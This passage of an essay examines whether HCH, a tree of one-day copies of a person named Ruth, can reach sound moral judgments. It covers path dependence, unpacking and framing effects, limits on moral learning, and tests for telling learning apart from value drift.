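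His work grew out of a puzzle about courts, known as the doctrinal paradox or the discursive dilemma. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One judge thinks both are true. The second thinks there was a valid contract but he kept it. The third thinks he broke the agreement but it was never a valid contract. Two of the three judges think there was a valid contract and two think he broke the agreement, yet two also think he isn't liable. So the verdict depends on whether the court votes on the two issues or on the outcome.

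Unlike the judges, the copies of Ruth agree about everything, but the same pattern can arise inside one mind. In a group of 100 voters, each with consistent beliefs, 40 might believe both P and Q, 30 only P, 5 only Q, and 25 neither. Majorities would then accept P (70 voters) and "if P then Q" (70), but reject Q (55). Ruth's credences match these numbers, with one voter for each percentage point, so answering yes above 0.5 is equivalent to taking a majority vote among the possibilities she considers.

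*From degrees of belief to binary beliefs* (Dietrich and List, 2018) shows that, except in limiting cases, no rule for turning degrees of belief into yes-or-no beliefs satisfies four requirements that each look plausible at first. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would help in Ruth's case, because the copies would leave all three claims open, but it isn't a general solution. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, copies could answer with a credence of 0.999 that each ticket will lose, and the thousand answers together would imply that nobody wins. A tree that collects millions of very confident answers could easily contain a similarly inconsistent set.

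According to List, an individual can avoid path dependence if she is rational enough, meaning here that she accepts whatever follows from the other things she accepts. Ruth's case shows why this may be hard to achieve in a tree. Her credences obey the laws of probability, and the conflict appears only when copies reduce them to yes-or-no answers.

Avoiding path dependence is harder for a group than for one person. List proves that no rule for combining members' views claim by claim can always avoid it if members may hold any consistent set of views, every member counts equally, and the procedure must settle every claim. A group could therefore reach a path-dependent answer even if each member's own yes-or-no answers were consistent. This counts somewhat against replacing the single human in HCH with a small group, though doing so would help against arguments that only Ruth finds irresistible.

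### Answers given as probabilities

The contradiction disappears if copies report credences instead of yes or no. One copy can assign P a credence of 0.70, another can assign "if P then Q" a credence of 0.70, and both can be right.

But these two numbers don't tell the root copy how likely Q is. Since the conditional fails with a credence of 0.30, the promise binds without requiring home care in 0.30 of the possibilities, and it binds and requires home care in 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. In the remaining 0.30, the promise doesn't bind, and neither answer says where Ruth's mother should live in that case. If she should never stay at home in those possibilities, Q is 0.40. If she always should, Q is 0.70. So

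0.40 ≤ credence in Q ≤ 0.70.

The root copy could fill this gap by also asking how likely it is that her mother should stay at home if the promise doesn't bind. A copy would answer 0.05/0.30, or one in six, and the root copy could calculate that Q is 0.40 + 0.30 × 1/6 = 0.45. If she doesn't think to ask, she might treat the missing number as an even chance. She would then get 0.55 and keep her mother at home.

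In this example, the root copy could just consult her own credence in Q, since she also starts from the baseline. But people divide a question because they don't trust their first impression of it, and for a hard question the baseline may contain no settled credence.

The gap grows with the number of parts. Suppose a conclusion holds if and only if ten premises are all true, and each of ten copies reports a credence of 0.9 in its premise. If the premises are independent, the conclusion has a credence of about 0.35. If they are all true or all false together, it has a credence of 0.9. If exactly one premise is sure to be false and each is equally likely to be that one, it has a credence of 0. The copies would have to supply 1,023 probabilities to describe completely how the ten premises are related. In practice, they would have to choose which connections to ask about, and the answer would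 depend on their choice.

### How the wording of a sub-question changes its answer

So far, each copy has given a claim the same credence however the root copy described it. Real people don't do this. Tversky and Koehler (1994) propose in *Support Theory* that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Dividing a possibility into named parts usually raises its judged probability, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. Dividing the alternative into named parts lowers the judged probability of the original possibility.

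Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, set out the theory's formula. Each description A has a degree of support s(A), which measures how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If A covers two possibilities, A1 and A2, the theory says that

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2).

Naming the ways an event could happen adds support for it, and judging each one separately usually adds more. For example, one copy considers whether Ruth's care of her mother at home will break down within a year. With invented numbers, the support is 2 for a breakdown and 3 for the care lasting, so the copy judges the chance of a breakdown to be 40 percent. Another copy considers whether the care will break down within a year because Ruth falls ill, her mother has a bad fall, or something else happens. This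 describes the same event, but the examples raise its support to 4, so this copy judges the chance to be 57 percent.

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) found this effect in doctors. They described a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy, and "none of the above". The others saw a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, that the short list covered under "none of the above". Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50 percent. Those with the longer list gave the same possibilities a total of 69 percent, and gave gastroenteritis 16 percent instead of 31.

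Another of their experiments is closer to HCH. They told 52 expert physicians about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack and asked each physician to judge only one of four possible outcomes.

| Outcome the physicians judged | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| He dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| He leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| He lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
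| He lives for more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, but the estimates add up to 164 percent. Suppose a root copy wants to know whether the man will live more than ten years, and her copies answer as these physicians did. If she asks one copy directly, the answer is 69 percent. If she asks three copies about the other outcomes and subtracts their answers from 100, she gets 5 percent. The researchers assigned the physicians to outcomes at random, so differences of opinion between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

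A different group of medical students judged either the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay or the chance that he would die during it. Their average answers were 78 percent for survival and 21 percent for death, which add up to 99 percent. The excess therefore appears when people weigh one named possibility against several unnamed ones, not whenever they are asked to judge a probability.

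Telling the copies about the whole arrangement might not be enough, since the physicians knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes and their estimates still added up to far more than 100 percent. The root copy could scale the four answers to add up to 100 percent, which would reduce the 69 percent to 42. This would remove the contradiction, but the result would still depend on how finely she divided the outcomes. If she had grouped the three shorter survival times together, the scaled figure would be different.

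The effect can also change people's decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether a woman with a fever and a headache needed a brain scan. Twenty percent recommended the scan when the description listed sinusitis as one of many possible diagnoses, compared with 32 percent when it also listed four more serious conditions.

Recent results are broadly similar but more mixed. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), a study of travel, reports that unpacking significantly raised people's estimates of carbon dioxide emissions but had no direct effect on switching. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated a set of 2003 experiments with 603 Americans. The experiments test a related effect, in which small changes of wording suggest different ways to divide up the possibilities, and people's estimates follow the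 division. For example, an even split gives each possibility a half if there seem to be two, but a seventh if there seem to be seven. They call their replication mostly successful, with weaker effects than the original and no consistent support in two of the tests. FORRT's catalogue of replications records the outcome as mixed in its entry *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*.

Unpacking can also have the opposite effect. Naming unusual examples sometimes makes a category seem less likely, perhaps because the reader pictures those examples and forgets the ordinary ones. People also tend to judge an outcome less likely after they learn the separate probabilities of all the ways it could happen. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, found that a small group of people who gave extremely low estimates accounted for much of this effect. People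 might be misreading the numbers. If the root copy reads that home care could fail in seven separate ways, each with an 8 percent chance, she should add the chances to get 56 percent, but she might average them instead and conclude that failure is unlikely.

These experiments involve estimates and, in the brain scan experiment, a medical decision. Moral reasons probably behave the same way, but we are inferring this, since none of the experiments tests them. A copy who reads about Ruth's duties of gratitude, loyalty, honesty and care on one side, and "her own needs" on the other, may feel that the first side is stronger simply because it is split into more named items.

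Wording can also determine which principle comes to mind first. People take more risks when the wording of a disaster problem emphasises deaths, as the philosophers in the larger trolley study did. Gold and List's *Framing as Path Dependence* (2004) uses List's model to explain why. In Tversky and Kahneman's original version of the problem, one programme would certainly save 200 of 600 people, and the other would probably save nobody but might save everyone. When the wording emphasised lives saved, 72 percent chose the certain option, but when it emphasised deaths, 78 percent chose the gamble.

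On this account, a typical participant is disposed to accept two principles. One is that it isn't worth risking that nobody is saved, and the other is that it is unacceptable to condemn some people to certain death. The principles conflict here, but the participant doesn't notice because she makes her choice after considering only one of them. Talk of saving people leads her to the first, and talk of deaths leads her to the second. Gold and List stress that such a conflict isn't enough to produce the effect. The two descriptions must also lead people to consider the principles in different orders, and Gold and List think researchers need to learn more about when this happens.

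A root copy who asks "How can I avoid abandoning my mother?" might therefore get a different principle than one who asks "How can I avoid ruining my health?" even though both questions are fair and the copies who receive them answer honestly.

The answer can also depend on whether one copy compares two options or two copies each value one of them. Gold and List describe an experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic with pairs of gambles. In one pair, the first gamble offered an 80 percent chance of winning $2 and a 20 percent chance of losing $1, and the second offered a 20 percent chance of winning $9 and an 80 percent chance of losing 50 cents. Each was worth $1.40 on average. People tended to prefer the first when choosing between them, but asked for more money to sell the second. In a later study in a casino, 81 percent of those who chose the safer gamble put a higher price on the riskier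 one. If copies of Ruth responded to care arrangements this way, a copy comparing two arrangements would choose one, but two copies valuing them separately would put a higher value on the other.

### The order in which a copy reads the answers

Even if the root copy chooses and words her sub-questions perfectly, she still has to read the answers in some order. Five answers can be read in 120 orders, and ten in 3,628,800. The experiments on philosophers, in which a single earlier dilemma shifted their verdict on the next, suggest that the order could matter even though she reads for only a day.

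If the root copy follows the half-weight rule and reads three answers for home and two equally strong ones for the care home, she favours home in 84 of the 120 possible reading orders and the care home in the other 36. The order of reading creates this problem for every copy who reads several answers, not only the root.

The root copy could shuffle the answers before she reads them, so that no habit of hers, such as always asking about duty first, favours one side. But she would still read them in only one of the 120 possible orders, so a random bias would replace the consistent one.

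Shuffling also requires her to write all her questions before she reads any answers. In Ought's examples, a worker's questions and answers appear one below another on her page, and she can use each answer to decide what to ask next. This is often more efficient, since it would be a waste to ask how to choose a care home after learning that her mother can't be moved. But it also lets an early answer affect which questions she asks later. If the first copy writes movingly about loyalty, the root copy may use her other questions to ask about loyalty and never ask about her own health, and shuffling the answers afterwards wouldn't correct that omission.

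She could instead use a fixed formula, such as the average of the answers, which is the same in any order. But a formula can't account for one answer refuting another, or for two answers repeating the same point, so this works only when the answers are simple enough to combine mechanically.

### Several divisions of the same question

A more promising remedy is to divide the question in several ways and compare the results. Ought gives a similar example, in which a worker who is asked how many dimes would fill a bathtub requests a few different approaches, gets a list of five, and has all five carried out. Ought uses the example to explain how workers edit a page, but the same steps would also serve as a remedy for path dependence.

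The root copy has to ask explicitly for different approaches. Because all copies start from the same baseline, ten copies who each read "How should I divide this question?" would give nearly the same reply. She could ask one copy for ten approaches that differ as much as possible, or give each copy a different starting point, such as the promise, her mother's happiness, or what a neighbour would say. The approaches would still be less independent than those of ten strangers, because they come from one mind.

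If the results disagree, the root copy learns that her answer depends on the division, and she can look for the reason. In the example with P and Q, she might notice that the three results agree only that two of the claims conflict with her view of the third. She could then ask how likely each combination is, and find that she had been treating a 70 percent credence as a certainty.

She shouldn't settle each claim by majority vote across the six orders. Four of them accept P, four accept "if P then Q", and four reject Q, so the majority answers are the same inconsistent set she started with. As with the three judges, the three possible results are each consistent, but their majority is not. A vote on Q alone gives a clear no, which fits her credence of 0.45, but she then has to give up either P or "if P then Q", and the vote doesn't determine which.

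The root copy should also settle on the divisions before she sees what they lead to. List points out that whoever controls the order of decisions can change the result without changing anyone's views. A root copy who tries ten divisions and keeps the one that seems most convincing can change her own conclusion in the same way. She could do this without meaning to, as a researcher might run an analysis in ten ways and remember only the one that worked.

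A few runs can easily agree by luck. If 70 percent of reading orders lead to a verdict for home, five random orders will all give the same verdict about 17 percent of the time, and ten will do so about 3 percent of the time. Unanimity among five runs is therefore weak evidence that order doesn't matter. It would take something like a hundred unanimous runs to give strong evidence that order rarely changes the verdict.

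Even then, agreement would show only that the differences between these particular divisions don't affect the result. Faults that all the copies share at the baseline, such as Ruth's failure to think of her brother, would remain however the question was divided. Agreement also wouldn't show that the common answer is correct, since a person can hold a mistaken view so firmly that they reach it whichever way they approach the question.

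Redelmeier and colleagues know of no simple way to eliminate the unpacking effect, but they suggest comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail and spelling out the alternatives to the one being judged. The root copy could follow this advice by giving each side of a moral question the same number of named considerations, although someone still has to decide what counts as one consideration. Tversky and Koehler found that people's estimates for separate possibilities exceed the proper total by less when they judge frequencies rather than probabilities. A copy might therefore do better to ask how many of 100 people like her mother would settle well in a care home than how likely her mother is to do so.

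When different divisions still give different answers after such corrections, the root copy could report the full range. "Between 0.40 and 0.70, depending on what I assume if the promise doesn't bind" is more useful to Ruth than 0.55, because she can see which question to think about next. She may still not know what to do, since part of the range favours each option. And if HCH is supposed to define her considered judgment, a wide range would suggest that she doesn't have a single one, or at least not one that her baseline determines regardless of how the question is divided.

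## What short-lived copies cannot learn about morality

Ruth might also lack a settled view because she hasn't yet learned enough to have one. A continuing deliberator could keep learning for years, while every copy starts with what Ruth knew at the baseline and stops learning when its lifetime ends. The most serious objection to the reset is therefore that it throws out moral learning along with value drift. The objection holds for any lesson that takes longer than a copy's lifetime to learn, that copies can't divide among themselves, and that nobody can pass on in writing. It is hard to say how much of morality is like this, so it helps to start with mathematics, where people mostly agree on whether someone has learned something.

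### Calculus in a day

In the comments under Christiano's post on HCH, cousin_it asked for the hardest problem that the ten-level tree of one-day copies could solve, and Christiano replied with his guess about general relativity. Still doubtful, cousin_it asked him to describe a typical day for people at different levels of the tree, but the exchange ends without a description. The difficulty is that no copy is ever more than a day past the baseline, however many years of thought the tree adds up to.

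A first calculus course takes perhaps 150 hours, so a copy who knew no calculus at the baseline would hardly get past the first chapters. But she can use results that she doesn't understand. If she reads that the slope of xⁿ is found by multiplying by n and lowering the power by one, she can turn x⁵ into 5x⁴ within a minute. Another commenter, Vaniver, describes how a proof might work. The copy at the top sees that she could prove a conjecture if she had three smaller results, A, B and C, and asks for each. The copy asked to prove A then asks for still smaller results. Vaniver expects a lot of waste, since copies in separate branches might prove the same result thousands of times, but a tree with a billion copies is large enough to tolerate it.

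This leaves open who thinks of A, B and C. Someone fluent in calculus sees that a question about a falling stone is about slopes, but a copy given a written rule may not see that the rule applies. If nobody has invented calculus yet, some copy has to notice that an idea is missing.

### Ramanujan's intuitions

Alex Zhu raised this problem in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019). To "epistemically dominate" a reasoner is, roughly, to know everything relevant that it knows. Christiano hoped that HCH could dominate any computation of limited size, given a somewhat larger budget. Zhu asks about an AI that proves theorems the way the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan did. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results and was famous for sudden flashes of insight. Zhu accepts that copies reasoning in explicit steps could check such results, as later mathematicians have, but sees no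 reason to think they could discover them.

One of Zhu's examples is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right, and the task is to find n and x. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on), which solved the puzzle for streets of every length.

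The algebra is short. The numbers on the left add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those on the right to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. Setting these equal gives x² = n(n + 1)/2, which is the same as

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.

This is a Pell equation, and its solutions come from the continued fraction for √2. They give streets of 1, 8, 49, 288 and so on. Only 288 is in the right range, with x = 204.

A tree of copies could find this answer without any insight by giving each of the 451 possible values of n to a different copy. But this search would never reveal that a single formula covers every street.

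Another participant in the Ramanujan discussion thinks people exaggerate his flashes of insight. They say an experienced mathematician could spot the Pell equation within a minute, and the continued fraction is then a standard next step. The commenter also cites Bruce Berndt, who worked through the 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and believes Ramanujan reasoned his way to all of them. Ramanujan's famous remark from his hospital bed, that 1729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways, repeated something he had written down years before.

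The commenter attributes the intuition to hundreds or thousands of hours spent on one area of mathematics. That makes it less mysterious, but a copy in HCH that lives for a day can't put in those hours, so that experience must already be in the baseline.

Wei Dai, who has written often about HCH, guessed that the copies would have to learn how the theorem-proving AI works and then reason the same way. He found this plausible but doubted that they could do it efficiently. The copies might first need a theory of how to reason when uncertain about mathematics, and the resources required might grow much faster than the size of the AI they were studying.

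Defenders of HCH also answer that the copies may rely on an intuition simply because it works. If the copies have proved a thousand of the AI's claims and refuted none, that record is a reason to believe the next claim. This inference is less safe when the next claim is one that nobody can check, because the AI might be reliable only where others can catch its mistakes. It is weaker still for moral intuitions, because Ruth can't prove the earlier ones either and so has no such record to rely on.

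### One long life or many short ones

Researchers also disagree about whether HCH as a whole, and not only a long chain of copies, resembles one person thinking for a long time. They argued about this in the comments under Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy and pointed out that "nobody in HCH thinks for a long time". He asked where people had got the idea that it would have the same benefits as one person thinking for a long time.

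Cotra replied with the example of choosing where to buy a house. She would have hundreds of cities to consider, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood has dozens of features that matter. With enough time, she would check them all herself. If she had an army of clones instead, each could check one feature of one neighbourhood, others could form an overall view of each neighbourhood, and others could compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left. Wentworth concluded that the idea assumes problems can be divided in this way, and Cotra agreed.

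Christiano thought that HCH would resemble a human thinking for a long time if all went well, and that nobody knew whether it would. He added that it isn't clear what 10,000 years of human thought would mean, or that a person who lived that long would still be trustworthy at the end. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the comparison didn't have to be literally true, and that it would be enough if a large team of non-experts could match an expert. Wentworth found this clearer, because comparing HCH to long thinking suggests that the two have a similar structure, which they don't.

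Richard Kennaway made nearly the opposite complaint in a comment on Christiano's post. He wrote that even if the machine simulates the human faster than the human can think, it will only reach the answer the human would have reached unaided.

Shah's version is probably the right one for AI safety, but it leaves out how a search can change what the searcher cares about, which matters for moral learning. Cotra's clones can divide the search because she already knows what she wants from a neighbourhood. If she spent a year visiting 300 neighbourhoods herself, she might come to care about something that was never on her list, such as whether old people sit outside and talk to each other. A clone could notice this too, but the clones who compare neighbourhoods would only read about it in a report and might not see why the report mentions it.

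### Long tasks in short shifts

Ought tested how well people can solve problems in short shifts. From September to November 2018, 103 programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require mathematics and code. Each person worked for ten minutes, then passed the code and a page of notes to someone who had never seen the problem. One of these programmers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

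The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so many problems got about as much time as one person might have needed. The longest chain had 41 players and failed at least partly because of one wrong line of code that nobody found in ten minutes. On another problem, the players' answer was off by only 0.00000001.

Participants said the notes made a great difference. One recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and, in a few cases, spending all ten minutes reading. The same person did best when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

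Short shifts might still work despite these results. The players were new to the method, most tried only a few problems, and Ought made no rigorous comparison with people working alone. The players were also strangers to one another, while a copy of Ruth would recognise her own way of taking notes. But the players had a big advantage over her, because the website told them at once whether an answer was right.

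Language models have since done far better on a simpler task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs without a mistake. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, this takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system made fresh calls to a model, giving it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, until one answer was a set number of votes ahead of any other. It threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted.

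The voting does most of the work. If each answer is right with probability p, there is only one possible wrong answer, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, then the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

Without voting, a model that gets one move in a thousand wrong has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. If a move must lead by three votes to be accepted, the error rate falls to about one in a billion per move, and the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle is about 0.1 percent.

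Other systems come closer to HCH with pointers. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab let a model keep a long text outside its context window, look at pieces of it, and call new instances of itself to work on them. Their models could handle inputs about a hundred times longer than the window.

So forgetting does not in itself prevent copies from completing very long tasks. But in the Tower of Hanoi, unlike in Ruth's question, every move is either right or wrong, the current position contains all the information the next call needs, and the researchers supplied the strategy. In ethics, finding the strategy is much of the problem. Voting can also make results worse. By the same formula, if a copy of Ruth has only a 40 percent chance of seeing what is wrong with an argument, a vote with a required lead of three lowers that chance to 23 percent. More votes help with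 slips, but they make an insight that most copies miss even less likely to survive.

In a 2019 experiment by Derex and colleagues, chains of people adjusted the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. The wheels improved from person to person, although nobody came to understand them any better. Passing on a theory along with the wheel could even hold the next person back, perhaps because it discouraged experiments. A group can therefore make progress that none of its members understands if it can measure the results, as these people could by timing the wheel. Copies who revise a moral principle have no comparable way to measure whether they have improved it.

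### Taking a copy's word for it

The philosopher Alison Hills gives a reason to think a correct moral answer isn't enough. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but realises it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know this, but says she lacks moral understanding, which for Hills is a set of abilities. A person who understands why something is wrong can follow an explanation of it, give one in her own words, and reach the right verdict in similar cases.

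The root copy of Ruth is in much the same position as Eleanor. Copy A tells her that an unforeseen burden weakens a promise without cancelling it, and she has good reason to believe a copy of herself. Suppose a neighbour asks her about a promise to look after a dog, made before anyone knew that it bites. If she has only A's sentence, she can say that the promise is weaker, but not how much weaker, or whether it matters that the owner should have known.

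Hills thinks this matters because people should do the right thing for the right reasons. If Ruth moves her mother because a trusted source told her to, she may act rightly without responding to what makes the act right. This worry is more about Ruth than about the answer, so someone who only wants an AI to act well might not share it. But weak understanding can also make the answer worse, because to combine A's conclusion with B's and C's, the root copy needs to know when A's stops applying.

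The obvious remedy is for copies to send reasons as well as conclusions. Hills has no objection to advice that helps a person see something for herself, and a copy can study ten explanations of several pages each in a day. These explanations can't contain everything the copies below worked out, but few people understand any of their moral views completely. For a question like Ruth's, a few pages of reasons might give her about as much understanding as a thoughtful person normally has.

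### Experiences no copy has had

The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a kind of learning that explanations can't replace. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they couldn't have learned without having it, such as tasting a durian for the first time. It is personally transformative if it also changes what they care about most. Having a first child is often both. Paul argues that people can't rationally choose whether to have such an experience by working out what their lives would be like and how much they would value them, because they can't know either in advance.

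The case against the reset is stronger here than with Hills. If Ruth moves her mother, she will learn what it is like to be the daughter who did it. She might feel relief on the first quiet evening, or she might feel for years that she had abandoned her mother. A copy who reads that "the guilt fades" has never felt that guilt, and neither has the copy who wrote it. The amnesia model at least let a judge live each life before comparing them.

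Ruth could ask other daughters before the baseline and bring their answers with her. Paul is wary of relying on such answers alone, because they may not show how a particular person would respond and because someone who chose this way would be ignoring her own perspective. Paul suggests that people can sometimes choose an experience to discover who they will become. Copies could recommend choosing for this reason, but they couldn't discover who the person would become.

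How much this matters depends on the moral question. People can know that torture is wrong without having suffered it, and A2's question about who can release Ruth from a promise doesn't seem to depend on what any life feels like. Experience matters more when comparing harms. Ruth knows what it is like to be an exhausted carer, but neither she nor any copy knows what it is like to have dementia in an unfamiliar room. The copies could easily give too much weight to the harm they remember. A continuing deliberator wouldn't know what dementia is like either, but she could sit with her mother in the care home every afternoon and watch how she responds to being there.

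### Learning to care about something

Paul's examples involve an event, such as a birth. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard examines changes that take years of effort. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to value classical music, which currently mostly bores her. She can't yet see the music's value clearly, so she relies partly on other reasons to listen, such as wanting a good grade or promising herself a treat if she stays awake. Callard calls the student's reasons "proleptic", meaning that the student acts in anticipation of a value she doesn't yet fully grasp. As the student improves, better reasons gradually replace these.

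The reset stops this process after the first lesson. If the student were the human in HCH, a billion copies of her could spend a day listening, and each would get only that first lesson. They could leave notes for a later copy about which recordings to play and what to listen for, but the notes couldn't give her the slightly better ear she would need for the second lesson.

Moral learning can also take practice. Ruth might want to stop getting irritated when her mother asks what day it is for the fortieth time. She already agrees with every argument for patience. She is trying to learn to see her mother in that moment as a frightened person rather than an interruption, and if she succeeds, it will be by failing and trying again. A copy can write down "see her as frightened", but Ruth has probably told herself that many times and still become irritated.

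This matters even though HCH is supposed to produce a judgment without changing Ruth's character, because character affects judgment. If Ruth became more patient, she might find home care less of a burden and notice things about her mother that an irritated person misses. Her answer about the promise could then change for good reasons. HCH can estimate what a more patient Ruth would say, but the copies making the estimate don't yet notice the things she would.

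### What the tree can still learn

These arguments are about single copies, and a defender of HCH can reply that the understanding belongs to the whole tree. If moral understanding is a set of abilities, as Hills thinks, it should be possible to test HCH for them. Someone could give it a thousand new cases about promises, ask for reasons each time, and check whether the verdicts and reasons hold up. HCH as a whole might pass this test even if no single copy in it could.

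Hills's account is about persons, so applying it to a tree of copies is an inference. The reply also defends the tree's answers better than it helps Ruth. She has to decide, and if she wants to decide for the right reasons, she has to understand them herself. She could keep questioning HCH until she did, but she would remember each answer when she asked the next question. She would then be a continuing deliberator again, with HCH as a very good teacher.

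Some moral insights can also be stated in a few words once somebody has found them. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker retells the case of Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly touched her and pressed himself against her. Wood struggled to explain to officials why she had left. When she met other women with similar experiences, they looked for a name and settled on "sexual harassment". They needed years of painful experience to reach this idea, but someone who had never thought about the matter could learn it in an afternoon. So could a copy, who could then use it to rethink events she already remembered.

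However, the women in this story found the idea by comparing different lives, whereas the copies in HCH share one life up to the baseline and add a day each. They can learn a great deal from Ruth's memories, and perhaps find a name for something that has bothered her for years, but they can't supply another person's experience.

The contents of the baseline are therefore very important. Ruth has nursed her mother for six years, and she has also made and broken promises, been tired and unfair, and forgiven people. Every copy starts with these memories, which include much of what Paul and Callard say a report can't convey. For the question about the promise, she may lose little from the reset. The loss is greater when the baseline lacks the relevant experience, which designers could try to address by choosing a different baseline or a longer lifetime.

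A harder case is a person who has the experience but hasn't learned from it. John Newton, the English clergyman who wrote "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships until 1754. He was already a devout Christian, and he later wrote that he had felt no scruples about the trade then. In 1788 he published a pamphlet condemning it. If Newton had been the human in HCH in 1753, every copy would have remembered what he had seen below deck and the command to treat others as he would want them to treat him. In principle, one copy could connect the two in a few minutes. Newton himself took more than thirty years, during which he left the sea, became a priest and came to know people who opposed the trade. A billion copies of the captain might have concluded that the trade was wrong within a day, if one of them had thought to ask whether it was and the others had listened.

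## Separating moral learning from drift, and designs with partial memory

Newton's change of mind about slavery looks like moral learning, while the nurse's growing resentment of demanding patients looks like drift. But both changes took years of ordinary experience, and both people ended up sure that they saw things more clearly than before. Anyone who wants copies to remember more than HCH allows needs a way to keep changes like Newton's and discard changes like the nurse's, without assuming which is which.

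A change in values might count as moral learning if the person would have approved of it beforehand, if she approves of it afterwards, if she would also have reached it by other routes, or if her written reasons for it convince a copy of her who hasn't changed. These tests draw on wider debates about changing preferences, and applying them to HCH is an inference.

### Asking the earlier self

People ordinarily can't consult their past selves. But if designers store Ruth's baseline, they can start a copy from it at any time, tell her what a later Ruth values, and ask whether she is glad about the change.

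This test works best for changes people already want. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that people can have sexist or racist instincts they wish they didn't have. Such a wish is a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. If a long reflection freed Ruth from an instinct like this, the baseline Ruth would be pleased. The test also flags the change in the nurse, who would have been appalled on her first day to hear what she would later think of her patients.

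The philosopher Derek Parfit described a view, the present-aim theory, that supports this test. On this view, a person should act on the aims she has now, without giving special weight to aims she will have later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares the theory to having an AI system judge everything that happens to a person by her initial values.

Newton is a counterexample. If someone had asked him in 1753, when he was still a captain, whether he would like to come to condemn his trade, he would probably have said no. The test would then have rejected one of the best changes of his life. The test preserves any prejudice that the person doesn't already regret, however serious.

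One way round this is to ask the earlier self about the method instead of the result. The captain might have agreed that a Christian should find out what his work does to other people and pray about it honestly. If doing so led him to oppose slavery, he would have approved of the change in advance without knowing what it was. But people differ about methods too. *Recognising the importance of preference change* notes that even requirements such as full information and enough time to think are meta-preferences. If Ruth had grown up in a sect that taught her never to read its critics, she might approve only of methods that kept her in the sect.

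### Asking the later self

A student who can't yet hear what is good in a symphony is a poor judge of whether she should learn to. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) formalizes a test in which the later self decides instead. Let τ be the course of events a person goes through, and θ her preferences at the end. D(τ; θ) measures how dissatisfied she is when she looks back. It is high if she would prefer some change to τ that was readily available, and τ passes if D(τ; θ) is at most some tolerance ε. The argument for this test is that people sometimes regret getting what they wanted at the time, and are sometimes glad of things that felt like sacrifices.

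The nurse passes this test easily. After fifteen years, she looks back without regret and thinks she used to be naive, but she approves of the change only because she has drifted. Complete drift does better on this test than partial drift. After five years she might still have felt a twinge of guilt when she ignored a patient's bell, but after fifteen the guilt has gone. So if designers chose the procedure that left people with the fewest regrets, they might choose the one that changed people most.

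Requiring both selves to approve would stop the nurse, but it would also stop Newton. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted that anyone can choose rationally in such cases, because a decision that changes the self also changes the basis for judging it.

More information might help in some cases. If the nurse learned that colleagues on well-staffed wards never came to share her view of similar patients, she might begin to doubt it. But facts don't settle every case. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates changes that come from learning or reasoning from what it calls genuine value change, which leaves a person's preferences no more informed or rational than before. Suppose Ruth loves solitude at forty and company at sixty, and has made no mistake at either age. Her change seems to be neither moral learning nor worrying drift, and her approval of it at sixty doesn't make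 it an improvement.

### Different routes to the same change

The designers could start five continuing deliberators from Ruth's baseline, give them the same books and visits in different orders, and keep only the changes that all five undergo. If one turned against care homes because she read a particular memoir first, the others probably wouldn't, and the designers would discard the change. The trolley experiments suggest that such order effects are common enough to be worth removing.

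The test fails when every order of experiences shifts values in the same direction, as the nurse's understaffed nights might. Sending some copies of her to well-staffed wards would help, but then the copies would differ in what they experienced as well as in the order. If they disagreed, the designers couldn't tell whether some had drifted or some had learned a fact the others had missed.

The test can also discard insights that are correct but rare. Suppose only one route in five would have led Newton to condemn the slave trade. The chance that five copies of him would all condemn it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, but the chance that at least one would is 67 percent. So running several deliberators works much better for finding insights than for judging them.

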